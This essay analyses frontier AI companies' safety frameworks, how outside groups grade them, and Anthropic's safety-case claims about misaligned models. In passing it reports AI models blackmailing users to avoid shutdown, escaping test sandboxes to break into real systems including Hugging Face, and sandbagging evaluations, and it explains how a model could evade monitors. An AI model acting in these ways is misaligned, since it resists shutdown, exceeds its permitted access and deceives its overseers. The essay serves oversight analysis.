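The most literal kind of loss of control, an AI system that copies itself and resists shutdown, no longer triggers a halt at Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's first policy treated self-replication as a reason for stricter safeguards. In October 2024 the company turned that threshold into a "checkpoint" because it had concluded that these abilities did not require its level 3 protections. Reaching the checkpoint would prompt more tests and speed up work on stronger safeguards, but would no longer automatically make those safeguards mandatory. In April 2025 OpenAI moved self-replication to a list of research topics, saying it did not yet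 understand the danger well enough to track it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a legal compliance document from May 2026, does have risk tiers for loss of control. But the company said the foundation of its approach was still the Preparedness Framework, which has no threshold for self-replication.

### When to act, and how much risk may remain

Capability thresholds can establish when a company should add safeguards, but not how strong those safeguards should be or how much risk is acceptable once they are in place.

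Suppose two companies' newest models can both help a novice make a known biological weapon, which puts both models at "High". Each company builds a filter and concludes that it has "sufficiently" minimised the risk, to use OpenAI's word. One filter lets through one dangerous request in ten, and the other lets through one in 10,000. With the same number of would-be attackers, the first company leaves a thousand times as much risk as the second, but neither has broken its framework.

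When a company applies stronger safeguards only above a threshold, a model just below it can end up more dangerous than a stronger model above it. Suppose that, without safeguards, the weaker model would add 8 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack and the stronger one would add 20 in 10,000. If the company leaves the weaker model unprotected and gives the stronger one a filter that prevents 99% of its added risk, the weaker model still adds 8 in 10,000, which is 40 times the 0.2 in 10,000 that the stronger one adds.

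OpenAI comes closest to setting a risk tolerance when it asks staff to set an "efficacy threshold" for each safeguard, meaning how well the safeguard has to work. The main text of its Preparedness Framework gives no figures for these thresholds. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* says version 2 reflects clearer thinking about how tests and safeguards fit together, but objects that the sections on safeguards generally leave out the level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". This criticism is fair, because a promise to minimise risk sufficiently binds a company only if someone outside it can tell when it has failed.

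Anthropic has moved a little closer to a statement about risk. For each threshold, it now describes what a developer should be able to argue, for example that small groups "will not become significantly more likely" to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing its models. This standard concerns the outcome, but Anthropic doesn't define "significantly" and admits that one company's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's.

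### How the promises to stop changed

In May 2025, Anthropic still described its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would keep the risk below acceptable levels. By then it had loosened several details. In October 2024 it extended an interval between tests from three months to six, after finishing its latest round three days late. It also dropped a required sixfold buffer between current models and the next threshold, because it could not predict capabilities that precisely. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level by the time it built models at the level below.

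Then, in version 2.2, Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers that its level 3 security had to withstand. The change took effect on 14 May 2025, eight days before the company announced level 3 protections for Claude Opus 4. Anthropic argued that the misuse it feared most required many people to have access to an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak was more likely to cause that than theft by one of a few employees. The argument is reasonable, but a company that revises a standard just before it has to meet it can't expect outsiders to give the standard much weight.

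Version 3 removed the central promise on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now publishes a table with one column for its own plans and another for what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. The two columns are nearly the same for weapons of known types. Anthropic will keep its existing filters and access controls, or better ones, and expects to meet the industry standard continuously.

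The two columns differ most on automated research. Here, Anthropic thinks a developer should be able to argue that theft of its models would not help even a state-backed group cause a catastrophe, and that no malicious employee, including the chief executive, could use them to cause one. The developer should also show that the models themselves are unlikely to cause one. Anthropic's own column lists the logging, testing and research described above. The company expects to lead the industry in these practices but does not guarantee how safe AI this advanced will be. Its Frontier Safety Roadmap sets more detailed public goals, on which Anthropic will grade itself, but the company says these are not hard commitments.

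Anthropic still promises to delay in two cases, both involving models that cross the automated-research threshold. It will delay if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, but only as long as it believes it has a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong case that the risk is contained, and its own safeguards are weaker than theirs. Neither condition holds in a close race with one careless competitor, which is when keeping a promise to stop would hurt Anthropic most. In that case, it has promised only to "strongly consider" a pause.

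These clauses became relevant in November 2026, when Anthropic said that the threshold had been met, but not by its newest released model alone. The promises to delay apply to models that cross the threshold, including, in the first case, any that Anthropic will "imminently" develop. Whether they apply therefore depends on how Anthropic judges its own position.

The old policy was also about to become harder to follow. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the automated-research threshold then in force, but wrote that it was getting difficult to be confident of this. Crossing the threshold would have required the company to argue in detail that it had dealt with the risks of misalignment. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model anyway.

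OpenAI retained its written promise to halt and faced a test of it within sixteen months. In April 2025 it had written that it expected to update the framework before any model reached "Critical". On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* announced that the company could not rule out "Critical" cyber abilities in Astra, a model it was developing. The company had also paused one kind of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned training run was still on hold, and many Astra projects were waiting for stronger security, while others that met the new requirements continued. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September, confirmed the "Critical" rating under the existing framework and set out safeguards for release.

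CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that by 5 November OpenAI was giving vetted customers a model built to find and exploit security flaws. None of this clearly breaks the rule, which requires a halt only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, and OpenAI writes that specification itself. The rule did come with a slowdown of some weeks, and OpenAI reported great cost and delays from the new security work. But the rule's 2025 wording, "halt further development", did not promise that OpenAI would stay below "Critical".

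### Anthropic's reasons

Anthropic explains version 3 as a response to a collective action problem. The danger to society depends on what all developers do, so a company that pauses alone may achieve little. If the others continue with weak safeguards, the least careful developers set the pace and the company that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models, which could make the world less safe. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

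Anthropic also found the old format too rigid. Earlier versions listed specific controls for future levels of ability, and the company now believes nobody can reliably specify these in advance. It would prefer outside bodies to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether those arguments are good enough. Until governments or auditors do that, it hopes to persuade the industry by example.

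This approach has some merit, because a promise that a company would abandon under pressure gives false comfort, and Anthropic is at least open about what it won't promise. The new version also adds duties. Anthropic must admit when it believes its models pose significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as risky. It must also explain in its risk reports why it believes the benefits justify the risk.

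But the problem Anthropic describes did not require it to drop the promise altogether, because Version 2 already had an exception for careless competitors. Anthropic could have kept its commitment to acceptable risk for the situation that it acknowledges still existed, and used the exception if things got worse. Instead it withdrew the general commitment before that happened. The new duties mostly require Anthropic to explain its risks, which does not prevent it from taking high ones.

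### Judging risk against competitors

The exception in version 2 is an example of a wider practice. The most thorough criticism of that practice is *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), published four months before version 3 and written by researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a nonprofit in London. They agree that it often makes sense to consider marginal risk, or how much a model adds to what people could do without it. But they worry about companies using a competitor's model as the baseline, because a careless release by the competitor then becomes a reason for those companies to weaken their own safeguards.

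They found signs of this in the frameworks of six companies: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. In October 2024 the company widened this to cover any competitor that posed a serious risk because it had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards, because its added contribution to the risk would be small, and would press the US government to regulate. The other five companies published their versions within the next six months.

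OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. Before relaxing its safeguards, the company must rigorously confirm that another developer has released a "High" or "Critical" system without comparable ones. It must also announce the change, remain more protective than the other developer, and avoid meaningfully increasing the overall risk. Google DeepMind's February 2025 version made its adoption of some measures depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The company removed that line in September but kept the option of weaker security for a model no more capable than others on the market.

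To use such a clause honestly, a company has to establish that the competitor's model is as capable and that its safeguards are weaker. Both are hard to know. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it had not determined whether its own model had passed the relevant threshold, and it would know far less about a competitor's. Safeguards are hard to compare because companies keep some of them secret and others don't show in a model's behaviour. Commercial pressure also gives the company a reason to err in its own favour.

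The company must also show that weaker safeguards would leave the total risk roughly unchanged. For misuse, Williams and colleagues think this depends on three doubtful assumptions: that would-be attackers know about the dangerous model that already exists, can easily switch to it, and gain nothing from using two models together. Someone planning an attack may well try the best-known chatbot first, even if a more dangerous one is available.

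The argument is weakest for loss of control. A terrorist who already has one capable model may gain little from another, but each misaligned system is a separate source of danger. If two independent systems each have a 1% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one escapes is almost 2%. They might also exchange code or strategies. A company that relaxes control over its agents because a competitor has done so therefore adds close to the full risk of its own system.

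Under Meta's framework, a model reaches the "critical" threshold only if a given catastrophe would not occur without "this particular model". If two companies release models that are equally able to help with the same attack, the attack could still happen if only one of the models were available, so on a literal reading neither is critical. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice. They also describe a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, where exposure at any two would have been enough to cause cancer. Each mine's owner can argue that its own precautions would have made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of the owners liable.

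Even perfect risk estimates would not prevent the accepted level of risk from rising gradually. Imagine that the riskiest model in use has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and that every company accepts a new release if it is no more than 20% riskier than the riskiest existing model. After five releases that each use the full allowance, every company has followed its rule, but the accepted risk has risen to 2.49 in 1,000, about two and a half times the original level.

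If all six models remain in use and their risks are independent, as they might be for loss of control, the combined chance is about 9.9 in 1,000, nearly ten times the original. If every release were measured against the first model instead, each new model could carry at most 1.2 in 1,000, but the combined chance would still be about 7 in 1,000. To stop the total from growing, someone would have to set a single limit for all the companies together and track the total risk against it, and none of these frameworks makes anyone responsible for this.

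## How do outside graders score the companies?

Three outside groups have tried to score what the companies promise and do. Their methods differ enough that Anthropic came first in two of the assessments and tied for last in the third.

### SaferAI's 65 criteria

Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after the Seoul summit. They published their paper, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, in December 2025 and revised it in March 2026.

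The graders took their standard from industries such as nuclear power, aviation and finance, and turned it into 65 criteria in four groups. Risk identification covers how a company looks for dangers, including ones nobody has listed yet. Risk analysis covers how much risk the company will accept and what it would measure to know it was near that limit. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and governance covers who makes decisions and who checks them.

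For each criterion, a company gets one of seven marks. It gets 0% if its framework doesn't mention the criterion, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for a partial answer, and 50%, 75%, 90% or 100% for fuller ones. "We may consider" earns less than "we will". One researcher marked three of the groups of criteria and another marked governance. Two more then checked every mark for consistency. The paper gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 marks, so companies and readers can challenge them individually.

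The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), a July 2025 grading sheet with criteria that match SaferAI's, gives the lowest-level weights behind Anthropic's score of 28% for risk identification. Anthropic got 50% for covering the risks known from the literature and 10% for explaining which risks it had left out. The two marks count equally, so they average 30%. That average makes up 40% of the risk identification score and contributes 12 points. Looking for unknown risks makes up another 20%, and Anthropic got nothing for it. The other 16 points must have come from the remaining criteria.

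Stelling and colleagues later gave Anthropic 26% for risk identification, 21% for risk analysis, 41% for risk treatment and 49% for governance. The four groups have equal weight, so the overall score is the average, 34%.

This was the highest score of the twelve. OpenAI got 33%, the median was 18%, and the Canadian company Cohere came last with 8%. Stelling and colleagues say they chose an aspirational standard, and that low scores may be natural in a field with far less experience than aviation. They therefore also calculated what a company would score if it combined the best-marked provision on each criterion from the twelve frameworks. It would get 54%, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where that company would get 75% and the median is 20%.

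The 54% is probably a little too high, because taking the highest of twelve marks on every criterion tends to select marks where the graders were too generous. But it helps answer the argument that stronger commitments are premature, since each of those commitments has already been published by at least one company.

Every company scored below 25% for stating a risk tolerance. A company can meet the basic criterion without giving a probability, by stating the most harm it will accept. It can do so with a scenario, or with an amount of economic damage from cyberattacks and a number of deaths from biological weapons. The frameworks often use words such as "severe" or "acceptable" instead. Most companies described research they hoped to do on loss of control, but few actual safeguards against it.

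Anthropic's 34%, the highest score in the industry, is for version 2.2 of its policy, which the company replaced in February 2026.

### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, grades companies twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, covers nine companies and uses 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

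The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from model documentation, research papers, benchmark results and other public material, and sent each company a survey. Seven reviewers then read the evidence and gave every company a letter grade in each domain, each deciding how much weight to give the indicators within it. The reviewers included Stuart Russell, the computer scientist who proposed a limit on extinction risk, and Yi Zeng, who directs an AI safety organization in Beijing. The institute converted the letters into numbers on the American scale, where an A is 4.0 and an F is 0, and averaged them.

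The table gives the overall results and the three domains that bear most directly on catastrophic risk.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | B- | D+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C+ | C | D |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D+ | C- | F |
| Z.ai (Zhipu) | D- (0.88) | F | D- | F |
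| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | F | D- | F |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | F |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | F |

Some press accounts rank the companies differently. An AFP story that NDTV published as *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* puts DeepSeek fifth and Z.ai eighth, the reverse of their places in the index.

Existential safety is the domain most closely related to loss of control. It covers a company's strategy for very advanced AI, its monitoring and control of its own models, its safety research and its support for research elsewhere. Six of the nine companies failed in this domain. Reviewers acknowledged some constructive attempts but judged them "entirely inadequate". They also said that "detection is not prevention", and so doubted two methods that companies rely on heavily: interpretability (studying a model's internal workings)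 and monitoring the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

Four companies' overall grades had fallen since the previous edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), which covered eight companies. Only Meta's had risen. Some of these changes may come from two indicators that the institute added to the domain on current harms, covering major safety incidents and military use. OpenAI fell from C+ to C by a narrow margin, scoring 2.28 when a C+ starts at 2.3. If the overall score is a plain average across reviewers and domains, OpenAI would have kept its C+ had one reviewer graded it one step higher in three or four domains. The institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how closely the reviewers agreed.

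The lower half of the ranking depends on what the institute chose to grade. Z.ai finished two places above xAI, even though xAI got better grades for risk assessment and safety frameworks and the two got the same letter grades for existential safety, governance and information sharing. Z.ai was ahead because it got a C- for current harms, while xAI got an F. That domain includes watermarking, user privacy and performance on safety benchmarks. These are reasonable things to grade, but someone worried mainly about catastrophe could fairly put xAI ahead.

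According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not respond to the survey. The five companies that did respond took the top five places. This may be partly because careful companies are more willing to answer questions. But a company can also lose marks by not responding, because the index counts participation as an indicator and because the survey asks about internal deployment, outside testing and whistleblower protection, on which there may be little public evidence.

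### Guidelight's marks for control

Guidelight AI Standards, which promotes safe practices in frontier AI, published a narrower assessment in August 2026. It used only public material to score Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI on six priority practices from its own standard for keeping models under control. The practices include recording and monitoring what AI systems do inside the company, suspending work after a rise in flagged behaviour, and having independent parties check the controls.

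The most widely reported marks were for a containment plan, which Guidelight defines as a protocol, written in advance, for staff to follow if they catch a model trying to evade human control. The plan would set out which permissions to revoke, who could keep working with the model, and when staff must shut it down. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) reports that OpenAI got the highest mark, 3 out of 5. Anthropic and Meta got the lowest, according to Inc. Russia.

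The five companies that appear in all three exercises compare as follows.

| Company | SaferAI, framework text | Future of Life Institute, overall | Guidelight, containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | C+ | Lowest, with Meta |
| OpenAI | 33% | C | Highest (3 out of 5) |
| Meta | 21% | D+ | Lowest, with Anthropic |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | In between |
| xAI | 16% | F | In between |

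Anthropic's results are less contradictory than they look, because a company can publish the industry's most detailed framework and the most research without disclosing what it would do if it caught a model escaping.

OpenAI's 3 is also odd, because it shows that under this method a company that has a serious accident and reports its response can overtake one that has had no accident to report. Assodigitale explains that OpenAI earned the score by suspending work, including training, after security incidents and by describing what had to happen before the work resumed. It had no formal public plan for the next incident. Steven Adler, Guidelight's chief scientist and a former safety researcher at OpenAI, linked the company's improved mark to an incident in which one of its models left a test sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then published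 more about how it isolates models that misbehave.

### How much depends on the graders?

SaferAI chose to weight the four groups equally, and the order at the top depends on that choice. If governance counted half as much as each of the other groups, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by about a point. Doubling the weight of risk treatment would put Google DeepMind ahead of Meta. But OpenAI scored higher than nine of the other eleven companies in all four groups, so it would rank above those nine however the groups were weighted.

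The marks also involve judgement. Cohere explains in its framework that it leaves out autonomous and self-replicating AI because it considers the methods used to study those dangers immature. Stelling and colleagues gave Cohere no more than 10% for justifying its exclusions. Another grader might have disagreed with Cohere's reason and still given it 25% for stating one.

OpenAI's score for risk identification suggests how much these judgements can vary. It was 27% on the July 2025 sheet and 32% in the SaferAI paper, although OpenAI issued no new version of its framework in between. The two gradings may have used somewhat different evidence. Either way, a five-point difference in one group changes the overall score by 1.25 points, which is more than Anthropic's lead over OpenAI.

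The graders aren't fully independent of one another, or of the companies. The Future of Life Institute divides its domain on safety frameworks into the same four groups as SaferAI, so when both rate the frameworks poorly, their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had designed their tests separately. SaferAI also graded a framework it had helped write, that of G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, which came third with 24%. Stelling and colleagues disclose this, and G42 may simply have scored well because it took good advice.

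Google DeepMind's ranking depends mostly on what each group counts. SaferAI scored it one point below Meta, whose framework describes specific routes to catastrophe and contains firmer commitments to monitor models after release. Google DeepMind's framework leaves more to the company's discretion, with phrases such as "if deemed necessary" about updates. The Future of Life Institute, which also counts research and tests of actual models, put Google DeepMind well ahead of Meta. SaferAI's score is therefore more useful for judging what Google DeepMind has promised, and the institute's grade is a better, though still rough, guide to what it has done.

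### From a high score to a low risk

Stelling and colleagues assessed the frameworks as written, and they acknowledge that a company may do more or less than it promises. They give the example of xAI, which had committed to sharing the results of its safety tests but released its model Grok 4 without the usual document describing them. An early draft of xAI's framework also set specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds in cyber tests, and the final framework, published in August 2025, omitted them.

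A company can also keep its promises and score well even if its process is poor. It might define its capability thresholds clearly but set them so high that a dangerous model would reach customers before crossing one. Or it might hire an outside auditor who lacks the expertise to find problems. SaferAI's method gives credit for having the thresholds or the auditor, but it can't measure whether either works.

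The Future of Life Institute looks more at what companies actually do. Its risk assessment domain covers the tests companies ran on their current flagship models, regardless of what their policies promised. The institute also found that Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonably reads well, but that the company undermines it by enforcing an agreement not to criticise Meta. Even so, most of the evidence comes from what companies publish, journalists discover or staff say in a survey. Only people with inside access can see whether the monitoring runs every day and whether anyone reads the alerts.

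None of the scores takes much account of how dangerous a company's models are. A company with weak safeguards may pose less risk than one with better safeguards and more dangerous models, so Cohere's 8% doesn't show that it puts the public at greater risk than Anthropic, which scored 34%. If a company's models quickly become more capable, its score can rise while the risk that remains after its safeguards rises too.

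Stelling and colleagues write that closing the gap between the median and the 54% could make the industry substantially safer, assuming that companies with better frameworks pose less risk. That assumption is plausible, since a company that has named the person who can stop a release will probably find it easier to stop one. But nobody has shown that companies with higher scores are less likely to cause a catastrophe, and this will be hard to show soon because no such catastrophe has happened.

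Smaller incidents are a poor test of these grades. Inc. Russia reports that AI systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta gained unintended internet access during safety tests and broke into outside systems. Two of those companies lead both of the broader rankings. But these companies also build some of the most capable models and may be more open about their failures, so the incidents don't show that good grades are a warning sign. For the same reason, having no known incidents doesn't prove that a company is safe.

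### Should safeguards count if nobody can see them?

Several companies have replied that the graders miss what the companies do in private. A Google spokesperson said Guidelight's report did not reflect all of the company's safety measures, but did not answer when asked whether Google had an unpublished containment plan. Meta also declined to say whether it had one, and pointed to its existing system for assessing risk. OpenAI said it had a process for restricting a model's permissions, pausing its work or taking it offline, and had already used that process.

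Mistral told AFP that the Future of Life Institute's grading framework did not suit its approach of releasing open models, which anyone can download and modify. The objection is partly valid, since a developer can't monitor or withdraw a model that is running on other people's computers. But that makes the checks before release more important. The three Chinese companies in the index also release open models, and they scored higher than Mistral. Releasing open models also doesn't explain why Mistral had not published the safety framework it promised in Seoul.

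Companies have good reason to keep some safeguards private, because a detailed account of their filters or security could help an attacker get past them. In Inc. Russia's report, Lily Li, a privacy and AI lawyer, offered the more self-interested reason that a company that breaks a precise public commitment may be sued for misleading advertising. California's law on frontier AI adds fines of up to $1 million when a company violates its own framework. Vague wording therefore carries less legal risk, even for a company that means to behave well. Stelling and colleagues reply that this risk is part of the accountability the frameworks are supposed to provide.

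Guidelight accepts that a company without a published plan may have a private one. But the graders argue that the public cannot inspect the safeguards, and so cannot tell a secret plan from no plan. If graders gave credit for safeguards they could not see, a careless company could claim as much credit as a careful one.

SaferAI's low marks for risk tolerance are stronger evidence of a real gap than low marks for security would be. A company may have excellent protection for its model weights without describing it in its framework, so a low mark for security shows only that the company hasn't demonstrated that protection. But outsiders can't hold a company to a risk limit or a promise to pause that only its executives know about.

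If a safeguard does need to stay private, the company could show it to an independent auditor, who would publish a judgement without the details. For example, an auditor could confirm that Google or Meta has a containment plan and that its staff have practised it. Stelling and colleagues already give credit for outside audits on some criteria where a company has made no firm public commitment.

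## Can a company show that the risk from its models is low?

An auditor who sees a company's private safeguards still has to judge whether they make the risk low. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that safety-critical industries have long used safety cases to make this kind of judgment.

A safety case consists of a claim, an argument and evidence. A lift manufacturer might claim that its lift won't fall. It would argue that the lift can fall only if every cable snaps and the emergency brake fails, and support this with load tests for the cables, drop tests for the brake and inspection records. A critic can then challenge a particular step, for instance by asking whether rust could weaken the cables and the brake at the same time.

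*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers should be able to explain in a safety case why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. "Safe enough" there means the system does not pose unacceptable risk, so a safety case also needs a standard of acceptable risk, which the companies mostly lack.

To show that the risk from misalignment is low, a company can argue that its model isn't capable of causing a catastrophe, that the model has no tendency to try, or that safeguards would stop it. Arguments about capability are usually the easiest to test, but they get weaker as models become more capable. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report uses all three kinds of argument.

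### Anthropic's eight claims

The report's chapter on misalignment covers two models as they stood on 15 July 2026: Claude Mythos 5 and Model 2, an internal model that Anthropic considered slightly more capable overall. Anthropic lists eight ways in which such a model could make a later catastrophe more likely. It could hold back effort on safety research in general, or sabotage particular safety projects. It could plant weaknesses in code, or poison training data, to help a future misaligned model. It could copy itself to outside computers, or keep running unnoticed inside Anthropic. It could interfere with research at other AI developers, or with decisions in major governments.

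**Claim 1** is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine the oversight Anthropic relies on to assess and restrain them. Most of the later claims depend on this one, because Anthropic often reasons that it looked for a kind of misbehaviour and found no sign of it. That is good evidence only if the model could not have hidden the signs.

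A company can test how well a model acts covertly by instructing it to complete a secret task while automated monitors try to detect it doing so. If the monitors nearly always catch the model, it probably can't hide much. But this conclusion assumes the model tries its best. A model that is good enough at hiding could fail on purpose, and the result would look the same as if it lacked the ability.

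**Claim 2** is that the misalignment Anthropic already knows about would do little harm. Lynch and colleagues recall earlier experiments that also showed misalignment, in which models from across the industry blackmailed a user to avoid being shut down. Anthropic considers the misalignment it has seen in Mythos 5 and Model 2 concerning but not catastrophic, because it found no sign that the models were pursuing any goal beyond doing their assigned tasks well.

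Anthropic acknowledges two gaps here. Sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability, is hard to detect. And as of 9 September, Anthropic had planned but not yet done a review of the transcripts of an incident that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported from its own testing of Mythos 5 (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026).

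**Claim 3** is that unknown severe misalignment of the pervasive kind, which would show up across a wide range of situations, is very unlikely. Anthropic gives four reasons:

- Earlier Anthropic models came from similar training and showed nothing of the sort, so it is "unlikely" in the new ones.
- Researchers have deliberately trained models to be pervasively misaligned, and the resulting behaviour was easy to notice. Anthropic says this makes unknown misalignment "somewhat unlikely". It became less confident in this reason after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July.
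- Severe misalignment would probably have appeared during training before it appeared in use, so Anthropic thinks it "somewhat unlikely" that the training produced it unnoticed.
- Anthropic's alignment assessment, a large set of behavioural tests and checks of the model's internal workings, would probably have exposed it, which again makes it "unlikely".

None of the four reasons alone shows that severe misalignment is "very unlikely", but together they can if they are independent. Suppose someone starts with even odds of severe misalignment, and each reason lowers those odds by a factor of four. The odds fall to 1 to 4 × 4 × 4 × 4, or 1 to 256, a probability of about 0.4%.

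All four reasons depend at least partly on misaligned models showing detectable signs of it. Suppose there is a 5% chance that the model can hide its misalignment completely, which would make the four reasons uninformative. The probability of severe misalignment is then about 5% instead of 0.4%, because a model hiding its misalignment would also produce clean results. For someone who starts with only a 10% probability of severe misalignment, the result is about 0.6% instead of 0.04%. In both cases, a small doubt about Claim 1 raises the estimated probability of severe misalignment more than tenfold.

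**Claim 4** is about severe misalignment that appears only in certain contexts. Anthropic is less sure that it would have noticed this, because those contexts may never have come up in testing. It adds that a model would have to get many things right to cause a catastrophe by any of the eight routes, and that current models aren't capable enough. This is one of the better arguments in the chapter, but it may not apply to a model released a year later.

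**Claim 5** is that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment. For most reversible harms, Anthropic argues that a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, many of them in monitored settings, that monitoring would catch at least one, and that staff would then fix the problem.

Monitors are much more likely to catch a model if it has to make many attempts to cause harm. If they catch only 30% of attempts and their misses are independent, the chance that they miss ten in a row is 0.7^10, or about 3%. But if they miss one attempt because of a blind spot, they will probably miss the next nine for the same reason. Some harms also take only one successful attempt. A model that copies itself to outside computers may be impossible to recover, so Anthropic argues separately that its safeguards would probably stop irreversible harms too.

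Claim 6 covers the worst case, in which a model is pervasively misaligned and nobody knows it. Anthropic says only that its safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe in this case, and relies mostly on Claim 3, that such a model probably doesn't exist.

The last two claims deal with risks that the first six leave out. **Claim 7** is that the eight routes cover the danger well enough. Anthropic's argument is largely that its staff tried hard to think of others, which is reasonable but can't rule out much. **Claim 8** is that nobody is likely to have deliberately built misalignment into the models. Anthropic thinks this would be hard to do undetected and that few people would have a motive. A hostile government might well have one, so the difficulty of avoiding detection is the stronger reason.

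### From eight claims to one word

Anthropic splits naturally arising misalignment into three kinds. For each kind, it multiplies the chance that the misalignment exists by the harm it would do unchecked and by the chance that the safeguards fail. The table shows which claim supports each rating.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Harm if unchecked | Chance that safeguards fail |
|---|---|---|---|
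| Known | Certain, since staff have observed it | Low (Claim 2) | Low (Claim 5) |
| Unknown, severe, pervasive | Very low (Claim 3) | No rating | Somewhat low (Claim 6) |
| Unknown, severe, context-dependent | Rated together with harm | Low (Claim 4) | Low (Claim 5) |

Every row has at least one factor that Anthropic considers low, so the overall rating is "low". The report gives no numbers for these factors, but invented ones can illustrate the calculation. If known misalignment would cause a catastrophe 1% of the time when unchecked, and safeguards fail 10% of the time, the risk from it is 0.1%. For pervasive misalignment, multiplying the 0.4% from the earlier example by a 50% chance of catastrophe if unchecked and a 30% chance that safeguards fail gives 0.06%. If context-dependent misalignment adds 0.02%, the total is 0.18%, or about one in 550.

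If we again allow for the possibility that the model is hiding misalignment, the chance of pervasive misalignment rises to 5%. In nearly all of those cases the model can hide, so the safeguards would probably fail too, say 80% of the time. That row alone now contributes 2%, and the total is about twelve times what it was.

Anthropic acknowledges this weakness. It lists four limitations: models might have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, their abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, they might recognise tests more often than Anthropic thinks, and context-dependent misalignment might be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

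### Why "very low" became "low"

Anthropic has rated the risk from its models higher as they have become more capable. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) called the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic described the risk from Claude Mythos Preview as "very low, but higher than for previous models", and wrote that it would have to speed up its work on safeguards to keep risks low. Its August report rated the risk as low rather than very low. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), the company cited recent cybersecurity incidents as the reason.

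In those incidents, Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during tests that were supposed to be simulations. The incidents count against more than one of the eight claims, because the models took harmful actions and Anthropic was slow to find out. Anthropic found the first three by searching about 141,000 transcripts in July. The search missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, from January 2026. Staff found that incident in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic had therefore rated the risk "very low" in both February and April without knowing about the January break-in.

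Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is much better evidence than the July search, but four cases are too few to measure how much the new method misses. A search that caught only half of all such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time.

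The new rating had little direct effect on what Anthropic does. Axios reported that the company had no plans to release Model 2 but was not slowing development broadly. The two promises to delay that remain in Anthropic's policy concern automated research, not this rating. When Mythos 5.2 came out in November, Anthropic rated the risk "low" again. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who reads these documents closely, tentatively agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*.

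### What METR found

METR has reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports since the 2025 pilot. Its access has varied a lot, which affects how useful each review is.

Anthropic shared redacted and unredacted drafts of its pilot report with METR, along with other material, and METR agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) that the risk was low. In March 2026, METR (2026) published reviews of two successive versions of Anthropic's report on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, which it had seen without redactions. METR expected Anthropic to update the public version to match the later draft.

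METR's May 2026 *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* was more critical. Anthropic's February risk report had argued that Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR, which had some non-public material to check this against, agreed with the conclusion but found that Anthropic had not adequately supported it.

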